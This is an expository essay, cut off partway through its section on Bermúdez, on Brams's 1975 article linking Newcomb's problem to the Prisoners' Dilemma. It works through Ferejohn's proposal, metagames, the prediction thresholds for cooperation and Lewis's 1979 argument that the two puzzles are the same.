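# Steven Brams's "Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma" (1975)

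## Newcomb's problem, the Prisoners' Dilemma and Ferejohn's proposal

In 1975 the political scientist Steven Brams published *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma*, an article in the Journal of Conflict Resolution that connects two puzzles about rational choice. In Newcomb's problem, one person makes a choice that a very good predictor has already forecast. In the Prisoners' Dilemma, two people would both gain from cooperating, yet each does better by refusing. Brams argued that when two players both face a Newcomb problem at once, their payoffs are those of the Prisoners' Dilemma. He claimed that cooperation becomes rational if each player can also predict the other well enough, and he discussed what this might mean for arms races and the overuse of shared resources. David Lewis's 1979 paper on the same connection is better known, and cites Brams in its first footnote.

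Brams began with a way of dissolving Newcomb's problem that he credited to John Ferejohn, another political scientist. The proposal is important because Brams's case for cooperation also depends on probabilities of correct prediction.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem in 1960, and Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers in a 1969 essay, "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". You face two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast your choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected you to take only that box, and left the box empty if it expected you to take both. You know the setup and the predictor's record when you choose.

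| | The million is in the opaque box | The opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for two-boxing is that the money is already in the box or it isn't, and either way you end up $1,000 richer by taking both boxes. Two-boxing therefore dominates one-boxing, meaning that it does better in every possible state of the world, and the dominance principle is to choose the dominant act.

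The argument for one-boxing uses expected utility, the average value of an act's outcomes weighted by their probability given that you choose the act. Let p be the predictor's accuracy, meaning the probability that its prediction of your choice is correct. Then:

- One-boxing: p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $0 = $1,000,000p
- Two-boxing: p × $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,001,000 = $1,001,000 − $1,000,000p

One-boxing has the higher average payoff when $2,000,000p is more than $1,001,000, which means p must be above 0.5005. So the predictor needs to be only slightly better than a coin toss. At an accuracy of 90 percent, one-boxing is worth $900,000 on average and two-boxing $101,000. Nozick pointed out that the cutoff would be different if each extra dollar weren't worth as much to you as the last.

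He made the remark in Martin Gardner's Scientific American column for March 1974, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, after reading more than 650 pages of letters about an earlier column. Of the first 148 letter writers who tried to resolve the paradox, 89 would take one box and 37 would take both. The other 22 proposed some form of cheating or objected that the situation, or the predictor, was impossible. Professional philosophers, by contrast, slightly favored two boxes in a 2020 survey reported in the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, with 39.0 percent for two boxes and 31.2 percent for one.

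Many of the one-boxers who wrote to Gardner thought two-boxers were trying to outwit the predictor, a view Nozick considered too simple. A committed two-boxer expects to get only $1,000 and still thinks taking both boxes is the better choice.

Philosophers now usually describe the split as one between evidential and causal decision theory. Evidential decision theory rates an act by what it is evidence for, so it uses the conditional probabilities in the calculation above. Causal decision theory rates an act by what it would cause. Your choice can no longer alter the contents of the box, so on the causal theory the probability q that the million is there is the same for both acts. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000q and two-boxing $1,000,000q + $1,000, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever q is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* contrasts auspicious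 acts, which are good news, with efficacious acts, which bring about good results. Allan Gibbard and William Harper set out the two kinds of expected utility in 1978, three years after Brams's article. Brams wrote of a conflict between two principles, dominance and expected utility.

### The Prisoners' Dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied games of this kind at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the name and the story. In the version that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, the police hold two bank robbers in separate cells. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, they go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, they get only token sentences for possessing firearms. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the accomplice, and confessing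 counts as defecting.

The letters T, R, P and S stand for a player's payoffs, from best to worst. T, the temptation, is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator. R, the reward, is what each player gets if both cooperate. P, the punishment, is what each gets if both defect. S, the sucker's payoff, is the payoff for cooperating with a defector. In each cell, the row player's payoff comes first.

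| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | R, R | S, T |
| Row defects | T, S | P, P |

Defecting is better against a cooperator because T is greater than R, and better against a defector because P is greater than S. Defection therefore dominates cooperation for both players. If both follow the dominance principle, each gets P, although each prefers R.

Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player gains by deviating alone. If both players cooperate, either can raise their payoff from R to T by defecting. If only one cooperates, that player can raise their payoff from S to P by defecting. If both defect, a player who switches to cooperating drops from P to S.

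The Prisoners' Dilemma has no predictor, and the ranking of T, R, P and S involves no probabilities. Expected utility can favor cooperation only if a player thinks the other's choice tends to match their own. Newcomb's problem has a similar connection built in, between the player's choice and the prediction, and Ferejohn's proposal concerns how to represent it.

### Ferejohn's proposal

Brams's abstract states that Ferejohn's resolution makes dominance and expected utility consistent, but doesn't explain how. According to the philosopher William Lane Craig's *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox* (1987), Ferejohn held that the columns of the matrix should represent whether the prediction is correct, rather than what the predictor predicted. Attributing this explanation to the 1975 article is an inference, though a well-supported one. Brams's book *Superior Beings* (1983, second edition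 2007) presents Newcomb's problem and then has a section called "Which Principle, and Is There a Conflict?". The book also has a figure titled "Newcomb's Problem as a Decision-Theoretic Problem".

| | The prediction is correct | The prediction is incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

The four amounts are the same as before, but the two in the bottom row have changed places. When the prediction is correct, the opaque box is empty for someone who takes both boxes and full for someone who takes only the opaque one, so one-boxing is better by $999,000. When it is incorrect, two-boxing is better by $1,001,000. Neither act is better in both columns, so neither dominates, and the choice depends on expected utility alone, which is higher for one-boxing whenever p is above 0.5005.

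The expected values are the same in both tables. The tables differ in how probabilities are assigned to their columns, as David Schmidtz and Sarah Wright explain in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008). In the framework of the statistician Leonard Savage, each column has a single probability, whatever you do. Ferejohn's columns fit that framework because one has probability p and the other 1 − p. The original columns do not, because the probability of finding the million is p if you take one box and 1 − p if you take both. Richard Jeffrey's later framework lets the probabilities vary with the act, so the original table yields the same $900,000 and $101,000 as Ferejohn's.

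A good reason for wanting columns like Ferejohn's is that dominance reasoning goes wrong when an act changes the odds of the states. A student makes this mistake if she never studies because an evening off is pleasant whether she passes or fails. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the general rule that the states in an adequate matrix must be independent of the acts, but "independent" can mean more than one thing.

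### The boxes and the original matrix

Redescribing the states does not rule out the original description. The million is either in the box or not, and those two possibilities cover every case, just as "correct" and "incorrect" do. Two-boxers say the original columns are the right ones, because nothing you do now can move money into or out of the box.

Nozick had already considered the redescription. He included both matrices, with the dollar amounts, in his contribution to Gardner's column, published the year before Brams's article. Many letter writers had argued that dominance fails in Newcomb's problem because the contents of the box are not probabilistically independent of the choice, whereas the correctness of the prediction is. Nozick replied that he had formulated this position in his original essay and rejected it because of cases like the following.

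A man knows that his father was either S or T. S died in his thirties of a painful inherited disease, and whoever inherits the gene for it also inherits a bent for scholarship. T had neither. The man must now choose between graduate school and professional baseball, and he would somewhat prefer the academic life whether or not he is going to fall ill. Craig gives the example numbers:

| | S is his father | T is his father |
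|---|---|---|
| Graduate school | −20 | 100 |
| Baseball | −25 | 95 |

Graduate school is better by 5 in both columns, but choosing it is evidence that S is his father. If the choice of career points to the right father 90 percent of the time, graduate school has an expected value of −8 and baseball has one of 83. By this reasoning, he should take up baseball to avoid the disease. Nozick called the reasoning "perfectly wild". The man's paternity was settled long ago, and playing baseball will not change it.

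Ferejohn's device also works here, with the columns relabeled "his career fits his father" and "his career does not fit his father". Graduate school then has a payoff of −20 or 100 and baseball 95 or −25, so neither dominates, and expected utility again favors baseball. Nozick's column does not include this matrix, but it follows from the same arithmetic. This is awkward for the proposal, because if relabeling the columns were enough to justify one-boxing, it would also justify the baseball career.

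Nozick concluded that dominance still applies when an act merely changes our estimate of which state obtains, and that it fails only if the act influences the state. But he thought an easy example could not by itself settle a hard case with the same structure. Anyone who offers such an example, whether a one-boxer or a two-boxer, must also explain why the hard case seems less clear.

The causal version of the objection is more direct. *Decision theory and partition dependence*, a post on an online forum, points out that your act causally affects whether the prediction is wrong. If the predictor has forecast that you will take one box, taking one makes the forecast right and taking both makes it wrong. The correctness of the prediction is therefore probabilistically independent of your act (its probability is p either way) but causally dependent on it. The contents of the box depend on your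 act probabilistically but not causally. Ferejohn's columns are therefore independent of your act in the sense an evidential theorist would require, but not in the sense a causal theorist would.

Schmidtz and Wright reach a similar verdict about a parallel matrix for the Prisoners' Dilemma, with the columns "partner plays like you" and "partner plays unlike you". They consider the matrix a mistake insofar as it hides a dominant strategy. In Newcomb's problem, they advise taking both boxes if you know that your choice doesn't affect the contents, and only the opaque box if you cannot rule out some influence.

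So Ferejohn's matrix removes the conflict for anyone who already accepts that dominance requires probabilistic independence. But it contains no argument for that requirement, which is what the two sides disagree about. Refuting dominance reasoning also wouldn't establish that one-boxing is right. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells reject the causal dominance principle behind the usual argument for two-boxing, but defend two-boxing on other grounds.

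The proposal also needs p to be the same for both acts. Weber (2016), in *A robust resolution of Newcomb's paradox*, criticizes Brams's article for taking the probability of a correct prediction as given from outside, and cites James Cargile, Isaac Levi and Ellery Eells for the view that it must depend on the choice. A predictor's overall track record doesn't show that p is the same for both acts. If 90 percent of people take both boxes, a predictor that always forecasts two-boxing is right 90 percent of the time, but everyone who takes one box gets nothing. If a is the predictor's accuracy with one-boxers and b its accuracy with two-boxers, one-boxing has the higher expected value only when a + b exceeds 1.001. For this predictor a is 0 and b is 1, so the sum is only 1. Craig answers that Nozick's story covers both groups, since in it everyone who took one box got the million and everyone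 who took both got only $1,000. That seems right about the original problem, but anyone who applies the reasoning to another situation has to establish both accuracies there.

Craig reports, with some hesitation about whether he has understood the condition, that Brams would use Ferejohn's matrix only if the predictor has no control over whether its predictions are correct. The predictor is usually right, but not by design, so its being right can count as a state of nature, like the weather. Brams found nothing in Nozick's statement of the problem to suggest such control, so he thought the matrix appropriate. This condition doesn't address the two-boxers' point that the chooser can make a given forecast right or wrong by what they choose. If the predictor does have control, then on Craig's account of Brams the original matrix is correct but incomplete, because it gives no payoffs for the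 predictor. Adding them turns the problem into a two-player game.

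## How Brams linked the two puzzles and argued for cooperation

Brams gave the predictor in Newcomb's problem payoffs that mirror the chooser's. In his abstract, he calls the Prisoners' Dilemma a "symmetricized" version of Newcomb's problem in its payoff structure. The figures in his *Superior Beings* suggest how he reached this result. They show a general payoff matrix for player A, then one for player B, then the two combined. The derivation below is a reconstruction that follows the same order.

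### From one puzzle to the other

Rank the chooser's four outcomes from best to worst:

- T: taking both boxes when the million is there ($1,001,000)
- R: taking only the opaque box when the million is there ($1,000,000)
- P: taking both boxes when the opaque box is empty ($1,000)
- S: taking only the opaque box when it is empty ($0)

If one-boxing counts as cooperating and two-boxing as defecting, the chooser ranks the outcomes as a player in the Prisoners' Dilemma does. The predictor can cooperate by filling the box or defect by leaving it empty. If the predictor, B, is given the payoffs that the chooser, A, would have with their roles reversed, B gets T for leaving the box empty when A takes only that box, and S for filling it when A takes both.

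| | B fills the box | B leaves the box empty |
|---|---|---|
| A takes only the opaque box | $1,000,000, $1,000,000 | $0, $1,001,000 |
| A takes both boxes | $1,001,000, $0 | $1,000, $1,000 |

This is a Prisoners' Dilemma, but only A's payoffs come directly from Newcomb's problem. Nozick gives no sign that the predictor would profit from cheating a one-boxer. A predictor that only wanted to be right would fill the box for a one-boxer and leave it empty for a two-boxer, so it would have no dominant strategy. Brams later studied games of that kind with the mathematician Marc Kilgour, and in *Stabilizing Unstable Outcomes in Prediction Games* (2017) they note that three of the games pose Newcomb's conflict between dominance and expected payoff. The mirror-image payoffs are therefore only one way to turn the problem into a two-player game, and they give B a reason to defect that a predictor who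 only wanted to be right would not have.

The likeness covers only the payoffs, so Brams had to add predictability as a separate assumption.

### The leader's calculation

Brams applied that assumption to both players and cast one as a leader and the other as a follower. The follower predicts the leader's choice and practices conditional cooperation: he cooperates if he predicts cooperation and defects otherwise. The leader knows the prediction's accuracy, p, but not the prediction itself.

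If the leader cooperates, the follower foresees it with probability p and cooperates too, so the leader gets R. Otherwise the follower wrongly expects defection and defects, leaving the leader with S. If the leader defects, a correct forecast brings P and a mistaken one brings T. The leader's expected payoffs are:

- Cooperating: pR + (1 − p)S
- Defecting: pP + (1 − p)T

Cooperating is better when p(R − P) is greater than (1 − p)(T − S), or equivalently when

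p > (T − S) / [(T − S) + (R − P)].

This is Brams and Kilgour's general formula for a predicted player, applied to the Prisoners' Dilemma payoffs. Its use here is a reconstruction of the 1975 argument, but it fits Brams's own summary in *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, a chapter of *Superior Beings*. He recalls there that he had shown how to calculate from the payoffs the threshold probabilities at which cooperation in the Prisoners' Dilemma can become stable.

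The threshold is above one half in every Prisoners' Dilemma, because T − S is always larger than R − P, so forecasts must be better than a coin toss for cooperation to have the higher expected payoff. The threshold is also always below one, because R is larger than P, so perfect forecasts are always accurate enough.

| Payoffs T, R, P, S | T − S | R − P | Threshold for p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
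| $1,001,000, $1,000,000, $1,000, $0 | $1,001,000 | $999,000 | 0.5005 |
| 9, 3, 2, 1 | 8 | 1 | 0.89 |

If the payoffs are 4, 3, 2 and 1 and predictions are correct with probability p, the expected payoff is 1 + 2p for cooperating and 4 − 2p for defecting. Cooperating is therefore better when predictions are 90 percent accurate (2.8 against 2.2), but defecting is better by the same margin when they are 60 percent accurate.

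The thresholds differ because the loss from a wrong forecast differs. Cooperating beats defecting by R − P when the forecast is right, and defecting beats cooperating by T − S when it is wrong. Cooperating therefore does at least as well on average only if the odds of a right forecast are at least T − S to R − P. That is 3 to 1 for the payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 1, but only 1,001 to 999 for the Newcomb payoffs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy writes the Newcomb payoffs as m + t, m, t and 0, where m is the million and t the thousand, which makes the threshold probability ½ + t/(2m). Subtracting 1 from each of 4, 3, 2 and 1 gives payoffs of the same form with m = 2 and t = 1, as if the visible box held half as much as the opaque one.

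Brams and Kilgour point out that they treat rankings as utilities only for illustration, and that other numbers in the same order give thresholds other than 0.75. The last row of the table uses utilities they apply to a different game. Its larger temptation payoff raises the threshold to 0.89.

A causal decision theorist will object to the leader's calculation for the same reason they object to one-boxing: in Brams and Kilgour's timeline, the predictor has already acted on the forecast when the other player chooses. The objection would not apply if the follower waited to see the leader's move, because the leader's choice would then cause the follower's response, but then the follower would not need a forecast.

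### The follower's temptation

The main difficulty with the calculation is that it takes the follower's policy for granted. Defection dominates for the follower too, so the follower does better by defecting whatever it predicts. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, a follower who expects cooperation gets 4 by defecting and only 3 by keeping to the policy. A leader who realizes this will expect S (1) from cooperating and P (2) from defecting, and will therefore defect, however accurate the follower's predictions are.

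Brams and Kilgour accept the point. They exclude the Prisoners' Dilemma from their "prediction games" because the predictor has a dominant strategy and would presumably just play it. Compare one of the games they do include, with the leader's payoff first:

| | Follower cooperates | Follower defects |
|---|---|---|
| Leader cooperates | 3, 4 | 1, 2 |
| Leader defects | 4, 1 | 2, 3 |

The leader's payoffs are those of the Prisoners' Dilemma, and the threshold is again 0.75. But the follower now gets 4 rather than 2 by matching the leader's cooperation, and so has an incentive to act on the forecast. Brams and Kilgour add that good predictions in their model do not provide a way out of a game in which the predictor has a dominant strategy. They note that other models do, citing an arms-race model that Brams published with two colleagues in 1979.

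Perfect information wouldn't help the leader either. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with David Hume's two farmers, whose corn ripens on successive days. Each would gain if both helped with both harvests. But the farmer who is helped first does better by not returning the help. The other farmer foresees this and never offers, so both lose their harvests.

Cooperating can be the leader's better choice even without certainty that the follower will keep to the policy. Let c be the probability that the follower practices conditional cooperation, and assume that the follower otherwise defects. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 and perfect forecasts, the leader's expected payoff is 1 + 2c from cooperating and 2 from defecting, so c has to be above one half for cooperation to be the better choice. If the forecasts are 90 percent accurate, c has to be above 0.625. The leader therefore needs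 both p and c to be high enough, and the calculation doesn't provide a value for c.

### Predictability in both directions

Brams responded by making the follower predictable as well. In his 1983 summary, he says that the resolution depends on both players' ability to predict. He concedes that this may be unreasonable to assume when an ordinary person faces a superior being, but finds it reasonable for rival superpowers with good intelligence.

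This too is a reconstruction, but the argument is presumably that a follower who plans to exploit the leader will probably give the plan away. The leader will then defect, and the follower will get P instead of T. The follower therefore faces the same expected payoffs as the leader, and both should cooperate above the threshold.

Combining the two forecasts creates a problem, because the follower is supposed to act on a forecast of the leader's move, and once they have it, their own choice is weaker evidence of what the leader will do. Suppose the forecast is cooperation. Let x be the probability that the leader cooperates if the follower does too, and y the probability that the leader cooperates if the follower defects. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, cooperating is worth 1 + 2x to the follower and defecting 2 + 2y, so cooperating is better only if x exceeds y by more than 0.5. But if the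 forecast alone makes the leader at least 90 percent likely to cooperate whatever the follower does, the gap can't be more than 0.1. Accurate forecasting by the follower can therefore undermine their reason to cooperate, even by evidential standards. With the Newcomb payoffs, a gap of just over 0.001 is enough.

A causal theorist would ignore the gap unless the follower's choice influenced the leader's. It would help if the leader responded to a policy the follower had fixed in advance, rather than to the follower's final move. Nigel Howard had already developed a theory of such responses.

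### Howard's metagames

Howard, a game theorist, set out the theory in his 1971 book *Paradoxes of Rationality*. A metagame is a game built on another game, in which players choose policies that respond to the other's choice or policy. Howard arranged these games in levels so that the players' policies would always determine one pair of moves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, without the levels one player might adopt "do the same as the other" while the other adopts "do the opposite", and no pair of moves would satisfy both policies. If both players chose to imitate, mutual cooperation and mutual defection would each satisfy both policies.

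In *The Possibility of Cooperation*, the political scientist Michael Taylor (1987) works through the Prisoners' Dilemma. At the first level, one player cooperates or defects, and the other picks one of four policies. Brams calls these players the leader and the follower.

| | Always cooperate | Always defect | Imitate | Do the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader cooperates | R, R | S, T | R, R | S, T |
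| Leader defects | T, S | P, P | P, P | T, S |

If the leader cooperates and the follower imitates, both get R. This is not an equilibrium, because the follower could again do better by switching to "always defect" and getting T. The only equilibrium at this level is mutual defection.

At the second level, the leader responds to the follower's policy. The leader's policy specifies a move for each of the follower's four policies, so the leader has 16 possible policies. Taylor's table has three equilibria. In one, both players defect unconditionally. In the other two, the follower imitates the leader, the leader cooperates with an imitator, and both get R.

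Taylor shows that if the players really were in this game, they should expect the equilibrium in which the leader cooperates with an imitator and defects against everyone else. A follower who switches from imitating to "always defect" gets P, because the leader then defects too. One who switches to "always cooperate" or "do the opposite" gets only S. The leader can't gain by switching either, because against an imitator the leader can get only R or P. In the remaining equilibrium, the leader also cooperates with a follower who always cooperates. That policy is never better for the leader and is sometimes worse, since it gives up the chance of T. Howard proved that adding further levels produces no new equilibrium outcomes.

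### What Brams added to the metagame solution

Brams claimed in his abstract that his resolution is consistent with metagame theory and "rationalizes the existence of a metagame solution" in a probabilistic, rational-choice framework. The "Imitate" column shows most clearly what he likely meant. In that column, the leader gets R by cooperating and P by defecting, which are the expected payoffs in Brams's model when p is 1. When p is lower, the follower sometimes copies the wrong move, and the leader gets S or T instead. Brams's threshold therefore measures how reliable the imitation must be before the leader should cooperate.

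It also gives the leader a reason to cooperate, which is a higher expected payoff. Nigel Howard made a different claim in *Prisoner's dilemma: The solution by general metagames* (1976). He called his solution descriptive, not normative, and said that it consists of showing that cooperation is an equilibrium of the metagame.

The same treatment can extend to the follower, although the calculation here is a reconstruction that Brams is not known to have made. Suppose the leader identifies the follower's policy correctly with probability q, cooperating if it detects an imitator and defecting if it detects someone who always defects. Suppose also that the follower's imitation never fails. Imitating is then worth qR + (1 − q)P to the follower, and always defecting is worth qP + (1 − q)T. Imitation is better when q is greater than (T − P)/[(T − P) + (R − P)], which is two thirds for payoffs of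 4, 3, 2 and 1. On this reading, mutual predictability means that the follower predicts a move and the leader predicts a policy. This avoids the clash between the two forecasts, but only if the follower still carries out the policy when the time comes.

### Whether cooperation needs a commitment

Taylor thinks the metagame solution fails on this point. In a single Prisoners' Dilemma without binding agreements, the players choose independently, and each must cooperate or defect, however much they reason about policies. A referee could collect the policies and work out the moves, but that would amount to letting one player choose after the other. Binding agreements could also make the players' choices depend on each other, but players who could make such agreements would agree to cooperate and would not need metagames. Taylor finds Howard inconsistent about where the dependence comes from.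 Howard sometimes describes actual bargaining, and sometimes players who act as if they had correctly predicted one another.

Brams's model is a definite version of the prediction story, so it partly addresses Taylor's complaint. A forecast can link two choices even if neither player sees the other's move, but it can't make a player keep to a policy that is no longer in their interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia's question about metagame policies in general applies equally to Brams's follower: why should anyone expect a player to carry out an intention if there is a benefit in ignoring it?

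The difficulty disappears when the players are computer programs, which can't depart from their own instructions. In *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988), J. V. Howard (a different Howard, at the London School of Economics) imagines a tournament in which each program can read its opponent's code. A program on a fast computer has time to work out what a slower opponent will do and then plays the same move. J. V. Howard identifies this as a first-level metagame policy and observes that the slower program in effect faces Newcomb's problem. It does best to cooperate. This setup matches Brams's leader and follower, with p equal to 1 and the follower's policy written into its code.

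Mutual prediction is harder to arrange. If two equally fast programs each try to simulate the other, they fall into an infinite regress and neither reaches an answer. J. V. Howard avoids this with a program that checks whether the opponent's code is identical to its own, instead of predicting what the opponent will do. It cooperates if the code matches and defects otherwise. He considers a tournament of five such programs and five that always defect, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Each self-recognizing program scores 13 points and each defector scores 9.

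These examples suggest that mutual predictability alone doesn't make cooperation rational for the follower. It can do so if the leader detects a policy that the follower will actually carry out, whether through a commitment, a fixed disposition or a program. Someone who accepts evidential reasoning could dispute this conclusion where the follower's choice remains strong evidence of the leader's, but Brams states no such condition in his abstract.

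### Rapoport's comment

*Comment on Brams's Discussion of Newcomb's Paradox* (Rapoport 1975) directly followed Brams's article in the same issue of the journal, on pages 613–619. According to Taylor, who disapproved, Anatol Rapoport had written an enthusiastic article on Nigel Howard's metagame theory, declaring that it resolved the paradox of the Prisoners' Dilemma.

According to Weber's brief summary, Rapoport's comment used Bayesian updating, the revision of probabilities in light of evidence, to raise problems with treating the predictor's accuracy as a fixed number given from outside. The summary covers Newcomb's problem and doesn't mention the leader and the follower.

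The leader's calculation still relies on the same assumption, since it uses one p for both choices. If the follower's accuracy differs between cooperators and defectors, the two accuracies must add up to more than 1.5 for cooperation to have the higher expected payoff when the payoffs are 4, 3, 2 and 1. The corresponding threshold for the Newcomb payoffs is 1.001.

Weber also objects that a fixed accuracy is generally inconsistent with an equilibrium in pure strategies, where each player settles on one move without randomizing. In his own model of Newcomb's problem, a predictor with even a slight interest in being right can work out the chooser's equilibrium move and, outside one special case, always predicts it correctly. Weber thus derives the predictor's accuracy, which Brams has to assume. Brams could reply that he never claimed mutual cooperation was an equilibrium of the original game,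 and that his players maximize expected payoffs against a forecaster of known reliability, but he would then have to explain where that reliability comes from.

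## Lewis's 1979 version and the dispute over whether the puzzles are the same

In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), the philosopher David Lewis used no forecaster, so he did not have to explain why one would be reliable. His version relies on the two prisoners' similarity. Similar people in the same situation tend to choose alike, so each prisoner's choice is some evidence of the other's.

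### Turning one problem into the other

Each of Lewis's prisoners can take a transparent box containing $1,000 and keep the money. A prisoner who leaves the box gets nothing for doing so, but the other prisoner receives $1,000,000 in an opaque box. Taking the $1,000 counts as defecting (Lewis calls it "ratting") and leaving it as cooperating. The dollar payoffs are therefore the same as in the reconstruction of Brams's game.

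Lewis sums up one prisoner's decision in three conditions:

1. I can take or leave a thousand dollars.
2. I may also get a million, but nothing I do now affects whether I get it.
3. I get the million if and only if the other prisoner leaves his thousand.

Newcomb's problem has the same first two conditions. Its third is that I get the million if and only if someone predicts that I will leave my thousand. Lewis removes what he considers inessential from this condition until it matches the third condition of the prisoners' dilemma.

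Lewis starts by arguing that a prediction doesn't have to come before what it predicts, since we credit new theories with "predicting" phenomena that scientists have already observed. An early prediction is useful in Newcomb's problem only because the chooser can't influence it. A simultaneous or later prediction would work just as well if the chooser couldn't influence it either.

In Lewis's version, no one has to make a prediction either. The million only has to depend on some process whose outcome could justify one, even if a machine moves the money and nobody draws the conclusion. Lewis's main example is simulation, which means putting a replica of the chooser in the same predicament and seeing whether it takes its thousand. The replica might be an atom-for-atom duplicate or a pattern of beads on an abacus, and it could be a rather poor one. The most readily available replica is another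 person in the same position, such as the other prisoner. When the other prisoner serves as the replica, the condition for getting the million is the same one the prisoner faces in Prisoners' Dilemma.

A poor replica can be good enough because the required reliability is low. Lewis measures reliability as the average of the probability that the process is right if I take the thousand and the probability that it is right if I leave it. Expected utility favors leaving the thousand when this average is above (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. If value is proportional to money, the cutoff is the familiar 0.5005.

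Two prisoners may not meet even this standard, perhaps because they are too different or both choose at random. Each should then take the thousand, by both dominance and expected utility. Lewis calls this case a "non-problem" in a footnote, but says it can still count as a version of Newcomb's problem because the conditions hold. Several later objections depend on whether one accepts that it counts.

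### What Brams and Lewis each contributed

Lewis opens by acknowledging that several authors had already noticed that the puzzles were related. His first footnote lists Robert Nozick's 1969 essay, Brams's 1975 article, a 1977 article by Lawrence Davis and a 1978 manuscript by J. Howard Sobel. Nozick, writing before Brams, had described a Prisoners' Dilemma between twins, whom Lewis cites as an example of extremely reliable replicas. Davis thought it rational to cooperate with a partner who is enough like you.

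Lewis thought "related" was an understatement because he considered the puzzles the same problem. The word also understates Brams's claim that they share a payoff structure. Lewis's own contribution was to argue that Newcomb's Problem doesn't require an actual prediction.

Brams started with Newcomb's problem and turned the predictor into a second player by giving it payoffs, whereas Lewis started with the Prisoners' Dilemma and treated the second player as a predictor. Lewis's prisoners already have the right payoffs, so he doesn't have to explain why a predictor would profit from cheating a one-boxer.

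Brams and Lewis also use prediction differently. Brams's follower consults a forecast before choosing, and the leader has reason to cooperate only if the follower rewards cooperation. Lewis's prisoners each choose without responding to anything, and neither has to keep to a policy that is no longer in their interest, so the follower's temptation to abandon the policy, which is the main difficulty for Brams, does not arise. But the argument for cooperating in Lewis's version requires the prisoners to be alike, whereas Brams's leader and follower could be very different people as long as the forecasts were good.

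Brams and Lewis also reached opposite conclusions. Brams used predictability to argue for cooperation in the dilemma. Lewis thought it rational to defect however alike the prisoners are, and to take both boxes however reliable the predictor is, for the reason two-boxers usually give. He regarded these as a single opinion, and said the same of the opposing view that one should cooperate with a like-minded partner and take only the opaque box. If he is right that the puzzles are the same, anyone who answers them differently is inconsistent, but their being the same does not show which answer is correct.

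Accepting that the puzzles are the same therefore doesn't commit anyone to cooperating. Philip Pettit's *The prisoner's dilemma is an unexploitable Newcomb problem* (1988) also accepts the classification, as its title indicates, but denies that it can be exploited. On such a view, Lewis could be right about the dilemma's structure without supporting Brams's case for cooperation.

### Is there always a fixed sum to take or leave?

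Lewis's first condition fits his own payoffs better than it fits some other Prisoners' Dilemmas. His prisoner gains exactly $1,000 by defecting, whatever the other does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that any two-player Prisoners' Dilemma can be written in this form, which is true if only the ranking of the payoffs matters. But if their sizes also matter and the payoffs are 9, 3, 2 and 1, defecting gains 6 against a cooperator and only 1 against a defector, so the gain is not a fixed sum.

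In such a game, Lewis's average no longer determines which act has the higher expected payoff. If the other player matches your choice with probability 0.8 when you cooperate and 1 when you defect, cooperating has an expected payoff of 2.6 and defecting 2. If the two probabilities are swapped, cooperating has an expected payoff of 3 and defecting 3.4, although the average is 0.9 in both cases. Dominance and expected utility can still conflict, so this does little damage to Lewis's thesis, but whether they conflict depends on each probability separately.

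### Repeated play

Lewis ended his paper by replying to people who refuse to trust their intuitions about "goofball cases" such as Newcomb's problem. He wrote that Prisoners' Dilemmas are Newcomb problems and are "deplorably common in real life". P. A. Woodward (2006), in *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem*, objects that the common ones are rarely played only once. Nations deciding on trade barriers, legislators deciding whether to support each other's bills and rival firms setting prices usually meet the same partner again.

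Woodward adds that someone who faced Newcomb's problem repeatedly would do better by always taking one box, provided the predictor was slightly better than chance. He concludes that Lewis's case for the dominant act does not apply to everyday dilemmas. Schmidt-Petri (2004), in *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners Dilemmas*, accepts Lewis's link between the two puzzles but makes a similar distinction, advising one box if the problem repeats indefinitely and both boxes if it occurs once.

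Repetition can violate Lewis's second condition. If my choice today affects how my partner treats me tomorrow, tomorrow's million is no longer causally independent of what I do now, and even a causal decision theorist may have a reason to cooperate. Woodward's objection therefore weakens the claim that real life is full of Newcomb problems, but it doesn't affect the argument about a single play.

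Woodward also points out that the predictor in Newcomb's problem does not rank the outcomes by self-interest. This is a weak objection to Lewis's version, in which the money could come from a machine, but a better one to Brams's mirror-image payoffs.

Sobel argues in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas* that only some versions of Newcomb's problem are Prisoners' Dilemmas. These are the versions with an equilibrium in which the chooser takes both boxes and the predictor predicts it, although both would prefer that the chooser take one box and the predictor predict that.

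### Can the other prisoner's choice serve as a prediction?

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez has attacked the third condition in more than one way. In 2013 he argued that a Prisoners' Dilemma could be a Newcomb problem only if the players were highly confident that they were alike. But players that confident can't take seriously the two outcomes in which only one of them defects, and without those outcomes, he thinks, they are no longer in a Prisoners' Dilemma.

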